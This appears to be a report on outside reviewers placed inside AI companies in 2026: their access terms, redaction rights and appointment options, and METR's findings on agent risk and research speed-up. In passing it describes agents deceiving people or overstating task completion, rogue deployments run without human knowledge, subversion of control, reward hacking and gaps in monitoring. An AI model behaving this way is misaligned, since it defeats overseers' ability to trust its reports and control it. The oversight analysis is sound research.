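The O'Brien–Fleming method requires the committee to know in advance how many times it will look at the data. With a later method, the *spending function*, the committee decides beforehand how quickly it may use up the allowed 5% risk of a false positive as data accumulate. It can then change the number and dates of its meetings. This would suit an embedded reviewer, who can rarely predict when a project will need attention.

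### Watching a stream of experiments

Suppose an AI system tries 50 methods, about as many as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and none of them works. If it tests each at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look effective. This can happen even if the AI does not cheat, and a reviewer who sees only the winning method cannot tell that it was the best of 50.

A reviewer could require each method to pass at the 0.1% level, which would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But that would reject many methods with small but real benefits. It is usually better to let the AI search freely and then test the winner once more on new data. A useless method would pass this second test only 5% of the time. The company should rely on the second score because the first is likely to be too high, for the same reason that trials stopped early exaggerate benefits.

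Both solutions depend on an accurate count of attempts. In Chen and colleagues' study, some AIs kept resubmitting an unchanged method. If the method is ineffective, making five attempts instead of one raises the chance of a false success from 5% to 23%. Reviewers can count these attempts if they follow the project or have a complete record from a system that the AI cannot edit, but if they receive only a finished report, they have to trust it.

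Blinding could also carry over from medical trials. An outside reviewer could keep a set of tests that neither the company nor its AI has seen, and use them only at agreed points. This would make it harder to train a model to pass them. But every result the reviewer reports reveals something about the hidden tests. If an AI received a score after each of its 50 attempts, it could adapt its methods to the tests without reading them. The reviewer would therefore have to ration the results and replace the tests from time to time.

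Reviewers can also raise false alarms. In the hypothetical programme that produces 100 results a week, two of them flawed, a statistical check that wrongly flags 5% of sound results will raise about five false alarms a week. Even if it also catches both flaws, about five of every seven alarms will be false. A check that wrongly flags only 1% would raise about one false alarm a week, but a stricter check usually misses more real flaws. False alarms matter most if an alarm stops the work, because staff who have seen five needless stops in a week will want to ignore the next one.

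A sensible review process would check again after a first alarm and halt the research only if results cross a limit set in advance, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not have.

Europe's form of rolling review is too slow for most automated research. Its shortest cycle takes 16 days, long enough to run six 60-hour projects one after another. It could still suit the few results that a company wants to use in a model for release, because somebody would have to approve that use anyway. The company could submit its test design first, then its training data, then its results, answering the reviewer's questions at each stage. CureVac's eight-month review is a reason to admit only projects that are close to producing something usable.

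Medical reviewers also have better measures of success. The propranolol trial counted deaths, an outcome whose importance was not in dispute. Even when a stopping boundary indicates that an improvement in an alignment score is unlikely to be due to chance, the score may not measure alignment. If all 50 attempts use the same flawed test, a statistical correction will not fix the flaw, so someone has to examine the test itself, preferably before the search begins.

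Some faults are too rare to appear in any trial. If 15,000 people in a trial receive a vaccine, a side effect that affects one in 100,000 people will probably not occur. In March 2021, after national vaccination campaigns had begun using AstraZeneca's vaccine, regulators received reports of an unusual and serious clotting disorder, and in April EMA concluded that it should be listed as a very rare side effect. Reviewers had examined AstraZeneca's data for almost four months before authorisation, and more time with the same data would not have revealed the disorder. An AI model in wide use could have faults just as rare, so a company would still need to audit it after release.

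## The terms on which outside reviewers entered AI companies in 2026

The reviewers who entered AI companies in 2026 had to negotiate terms with the companies they were about to examine, and those terms determine what they can see, whom they can talk to and what they may publish. The reviewers lacked the leverage of a regulator such as the European Medicines Agency, which can insist on seeing a company's data because nobody may sell a medicine in the EU without approval.

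### From a pledge to signed agreements

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders thought the whole field should soon slow down. A company is unlikely to slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals have too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators in every frontier company.

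*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which each company would give a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies joined. The pledge does not mention the results of safety research, although evaluators could hardly assess a training process without looking at some of the research behind it.

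Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In its open letter six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed calls for embedded evaluators from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The letter cited no such call from Meta. These calls were social media posts, which commit a company to very little, but Anthropic and OpenAI later signed agreements with evaluators.

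Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Amodei's, because a company could keep it by partnering with an auditor who works off-site and reads only finished reports.

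Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would simulate attacks on Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

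OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### What the reviewers may examine

OpenAI gave each of its four groups a different subject. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

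Of the outside reviewers, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the subject closest to safety research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). If an automated researcher relied on a faulty test, all its results could be wrong.

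Transluce's staff will work inside the company, but much of the evidence they see will come from earlier training and test runs, so a good part of their work will be retrospective audit. METR will similarly rely on saved versions of a model and records of its behaviour. Goodfire's work on training runs comes closest to concurrent review, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers rather than the public.

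The terms of three of the arrangements show how much embedding can vary.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
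| Questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Payment | No cash, but METR accepts free use of models | Market rates under Apollo's usual policy | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
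| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff whom OpenAI has approved | Assessors can ask OpenAI for further contacts |
| Power to halt | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Some details of METR's arrangement come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic gave the six METR researchers company laptops and office space.

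Reviewers who cannot halt work can only appeal to someone else when they find something serious. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

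### Redaction rights in practice

METR's terms at Anthropic changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a review that METR agreed to before the new arrangement began. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could remove any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments but did not alter their conclusions.

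Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto. It can still ask METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a much broader right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

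METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had been unable to discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. The October announcement is also hard to reconcile with the November report, unless this assessment had separate terms or the narrow categories are broader than they sound.

Automated research makes this problem worse. To judge whether an AI system does research well, a reviewer needs to know which methods it tried, how much computing power it used and how its work affected the next model. A competitor would want the same information. A company could therefore have a legitimate commercial reason to remove most of the evidence from any public report on its automated research.

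Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it may examine at least one of them. OpenAI could use an unreleased model for research long before the public sees it, and a report limited to released models would leave out how that model behaved. Transluce can still say publicly if OpenAI's redactions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

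### The Forum's five conditions

The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside testing, is specific enough to judge these terms against. Its signatories ask for independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. The letter is not binding, and many of the signatories work for organisations that want to be evaluators.

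Accenture has the most obvious independence problem, because it does other significant business with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. If its evaluators upset Anthropic, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation contract. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

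Goodfire's case is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks like ordinary contract work, because the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may find this work useful and may act on it faster than on a public report, but the public would learn less from it.

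Both companies have a good range of evaluators. OpenAI has four with different specialities, and Anthropic has at least three. The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff. This would be particularly valuable at OpenAI, where METR and Apollo will both look for misaligned behaviour that existing safeguards might miss, and their results could overlap.

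OpenAI's redaction rights are broader than the Forum recommends. The Forum would let a company remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also lets the company remove other non-public information. Anthropic's October terms are much closer to the Forum's recommendation, if they apply in practice. OpenAI does better on another part of this condition, because Transluce can communicate directly with the company's board or a similar body, as the Forum recommends.

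Protection from retaliation is harder to arrange by contract. The Forum asks for safeguards against hostile lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't retaliate by cutting its funding. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, and the details still depend on OpenAI, so a dispute could put that assessment at risk.

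The two companies differ most clearly in the access they give reviewers. METR's tools and staff contacts at Anthropic are close to the Forum's standard. Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

### How far OpenAI fell short of its pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several AI safety researchers considered the November agreements much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where employees discuss their work. Only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

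Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches one of its evaluators but is not on the approved list. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence therefore has little reason to approach Apollo. By contrast, workers at an American nuclear plant can take safety concerns to the resident inspector.

Apollo also cannot publish something just because an employee said it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a true account when OpenAI won't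 confirm it and no other evidence survives.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the groups were receiving deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both her claim and the criticism can be true, because an evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still know little about how the company makes decisions.

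Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original promise. He is concerned that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord, it may already have done enough. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

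A pilot is a sensible way to begin because both sides need to learn how to protect secrets and handle disputes. Transluce's planned 2027 assessment will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions. If the terms still exclude internal messages, open conversations with staff and public results on internal models, it will be hard to describe the first round as only a cautious start.

### Apollo's four claims

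Apollo's work at OpenAI is organised around safety claims that evidence could support or contradict. This is close to a *safety case*, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough. An evaluator told only to look around may produce interesting observations that do not settle anything, whereas a specific claim lets both sides know what they are disagreeing about.

The four claims concern subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempt to undermine the methods for aligning or controlling it or its successors:

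1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The claims cover most of a model's life because Apollo Research thinks testing only the final version leaves out too much. Apollo has pointed out that a misaligned model could interfere with its successor long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the remaining three.

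The claims also depend on each other. Finding no subversion in tests or internal use means little unless OpenAI would have detected it. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times, and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. They would miss all three 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If they caught 90% of attempts, the chance of missing all three would be 0.1%. Apollo therefore needs a good estimate of the detection rate before it can conclude much from finding no subversion.

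The training claim may be the hardest to establish. Apollo will have access to selected training data, saved versions of models and records of changes OpenAI made during training. Finding a reward that clearly encouraged a model to deceive its monitors would refute the claim, but failing to find one in a selection of the data would not prove that none existed. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour what the grader rewarded over what users asked for as reinforcement learning continued, which is a reason to examine the training closely.

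Cotra doubts that the field is ready to verify claims of this kind. She argues that companies do not yet make standardised statements about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might mean only that the model learned during training to pass it.

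Apollo's design partly addresses this objection because its claims are more precise than a general assurance that a model is safe, but it does not solve the problem of measurement. Apollo plans to state which questions it could not assess, and the pilot's most useful result might be a list of claims that nobody can currently test.

The same approach could cover automated research. A company might claim that a set of training examples reduces deception in its production model, that the benefit persists through later training, and that the AI system reported every method it tried. An embedded reviewer could test each claim before the company relied on the result. Apollo's four claims don't cover automated research, since they all concern how models behave and how well the company can monitor that behaviour. Apollo could find all four true even if the research behind the company's safety methods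 contained serious errors.

### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges argues in an essay that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic, no matter how good its access is. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, but most of its objections do not depend on those terms.

Its main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. The NRC's rules for resident inspectors are also stricter.

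METR has disclosed these ties, so readers can take them into account, but the conflict remains. The field is small, and a rule against reviewers with friends at an AI company might exclude many of the people who understand the work best. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be fairly cheap, and METR could then keep the people with the closest ties off the Anthropic assessment.

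The financial objection is weaker. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges says could be worth millions of dollars. But any evaluator needs to use the models it tests, and METR could not spend this free access on salaries. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

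Gyges has a stronger point about numbers. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has six researchers at Anthropic, fewer than half as many people as the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest bank holding companies in 2014. They could investigate a few important questions well but could not follow everything the company does.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Gyges contrasts this with government regulation, which a company cannot simply leave, and argues that Anthropic could at least have given an auditor powers that a court would enforce. The October terms partly address this objection because Anthropic can no longer block a critical report. If Anthropic expelled METR after such a report, the public would probably hear about it. The publicity would damage Anthropic's reputation, but METR would still have no way to continue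 its work.

The comparison with bank supervision is misleading in an important respect, because the reassuring studies of capture looked at government examiners with power over banks. METR is not part of government and has no such power over AI companies. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for the safety of its models, which is a more modest claim than Amodei's analogy suggests.

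### Who should appoint the reviewers

Most of these problems arise because the company chooses its own reviewers. This arrangement was quick to set up, and Anthropic had METR staff inside within weeks of Amodei's pledge. But the company also decides how long the reviewers stay and what they can see, and it may prefer reviewers who are easy to work with.

**Licensed private bodies** would transfer some of these decisions to government. Under most such proposals, the government sets safety goals and licenses *independent verification organisations*, which compete to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand the technology better than officials do and could update their standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions:

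- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations. These would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. The bill failed in the 2026 session.
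- Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. The state may approve up to five organisations, and their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest towards solving the problem of authority, because a large developer could no longer refuse all outside review. But the Act would not require the developer to give its auditor continuous access. The developer could perhaps comply with an annual review of documents, which would miss most automated research while it was under way.

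Developers would also typically choose and pay their certifier. AI Frontiers argues that this rewards lenient certifiers, since developers can switch to another. Competition could then lower standards, although supporters of licensing expect it to raise them. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke the licences of overly lenient certifiers.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to choose a competent reviewer. Insurance should work best for accidents frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. It is less suited to a faulty research result that damages several generations of models, because years might pass before anyone traced the harm to its cause, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer could cover.

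The government could also appoint **private evaluators** such as METR, require companies to admit them and have them report to a government agency. Officials, rather than the evaluators, could then give orders based on the findings. The government could start quickly because it would not need to recruit a large technical staff, and employees might talk more openly to researchers they already know. The arrangement would also keep officials out of the companies' daily business, where some people would find their presence intrusive.

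This would remove much of the company's leverage, because it could neither choose nor dismiss its reviewers. Friendships would remain, so the government would need to rotate evaluators between companies and build up more than one or two organisations. The government would also need some experts of its own, or an evaluator's warning might never reach anyone who understood it, as happened at Davis-Besse.

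Much would also depend on the legal basis. If the White House only asked companies to cooperate, they might agree in order to avoid something worse, but a later administration could lose interest. A law would last longer and could specify what the evaluators may see, but Congress would take longer to pass it.

**State inspectors** would have the most access under a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow development. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything on the company's systems. Because of the volume of records, they could use AI agents to search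 for possible violations, then examine what the agents found themselves.

One objection is that each country would expose its companies' secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are already easy to steal, because employees move between companies and determined governments can hack or bribe their way in. That may be true, but a government might still prefer the risk of theft to handing over the information. Inspectors could also miss a secret project at an undeclared site, so the proposal would count the specialised chips that manufacturers sell and compare the total with the computing power at declared sites.

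Whole-Lab Inspection would give reviewers the internal messages and records that OpenAI's evaluators lack. But its inspectors would mainly enforce limits on research, such as a ban on AI systems that improve AI without human involvement, and would not need to decide whether a safety result was correct.

Inspectors would still face difficult scientific judgements. AI Frontiers suggests that a slowdown could allow training that improves specific safety measures, provided it does not make models much more capable. An inspector who found an AI system testing 50 ways to reduce deception would have to decide whether the project qualified, which could be difficult because the same training might improve both safety and general ability.

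## What the first embedded assessments of AI companies found

METR carried out nearly all of the high-access assessments whose findings are public so far. Like medical case reports, which each describe a single patient, these assessments can show that something happens but not how often. The companies also chose to take part, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that had no reviewers.

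### A pilot at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mainly examines whether those agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed each company, including its unreleased models, whereas outside assessments usually examine one model around the time of its release. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly.

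Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what their models could do, how fast the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public report. METR published the public report in May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

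METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
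- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of AI agents and found several weaknesses.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

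The finding about motive is the most worrying for automated research, because an agent that pretends to have finished a hard task could also make up a safety result. METR saw some of this cheating in its own tests, but the pilot did not examine whether any company had relied on a false result.

Some of the evidence depended on the companies' honesty. METR thought monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also measured how well models performed without written reasoning, but it had no comparable test of what the companies had done in training.

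### How working relationships affected the pilot

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this influenced the design of the pilot and some of its judgements. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main conclusion.

Any company could also leave without public mention until it approved the use of its information. Readers would not know if a company had left after an embarrassing discovery. The four companies in the report are those that chose to stay, and they may have had less to hide than any that dropped out.

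METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas bank supervisors compare banks in their horizontal reviews. METR had information about monitoring at four competing companies, and a comparison could have put pressure on the weakest to improve.

Each of these choices is defensible, but they all favoured the companies. This resembles capture, even though nobody acted dishonestly and METR disclosed what it had done. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

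### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's longest assessment concerned how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

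METR had broad but limited access. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the argument rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for each model.

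### How the index works

An average of test scores would be misleading, because newer models take harder tests. The index instead uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a common form of the method, a model with ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

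Here *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the test's difficulty should score 73%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. Another 10 points of ability would raise the score by only about one percentage point, so an easy test can barely distinguish two strong models.

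This is a growing problem for the index because Anthropic's models now do very well on many of its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The method does not require every model to take every test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. But a single score can be based on far fewer tests. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic as saying it used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

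To detect an acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. They calculate the acceleration by dividing the slope of the second line by the slope of the first. METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

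### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. An index has no natural unit, so the analyst has to assume how the difficulty of tests is distributed. Assuming larger gaps in difficulty between the hardest tests makes recent progress look faster. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

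The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the lower figure less relevant to Anthropic.

Unreleased models made the most visible difference to the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation less plausible. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which outsiders could not have determined from product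 launches.

Both explanations could be partly right. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the graph quite well. The public evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, this means it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

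The interviews suggest that AI might have helped researchers try more ideas. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that individuals can work much faster while overall progress speeds up much less. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.

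Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Call the usual yearly contribution of compute *c* and that of better methods *s*, measured so that they add up to total progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, better methods must arrive *m* times as fast, where:

**c + ms = 2(c + s), so m = 2 + c/s**

*m* is 3 if compute normally contributes as much as better methods do, and 2.5 if it contributes half as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

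Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress only by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. To find better methods two to three times as fast, researchers would need four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement is not strong evidence, because the model is rough and the polls relied on emoji reactions.

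### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which removed most of METR's best evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the report's most important conclusions, and outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

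The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement is mildly reassuring about METR's reading of the data, though he is not independent of Anthropic.

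Halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have been especially useful because the index measures only capability. Even if AI has doubled the pace of capability research, outsiders do not know whether safety research has kept up or how much computing power it receives.

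One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR handled this sensibly, but people who study regulatory capture worry that bank examiners will go easy on banks that might hire them, and this offer is an early example of the same incentive for people who assess AI companies.

### What private access changed

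In August, Anthropic published a *risk report*, its own assessment of the dangers its models posed up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the public version. In it, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not think the speed had doubled.

A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already had.

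METR could compare the public report with a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

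The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was some distance from its threshold, when its own staff were unsure whether the company had crossed it. A reviewer who saw only the public report could not have noticed the discrepancy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the end of the period the risk report covered.

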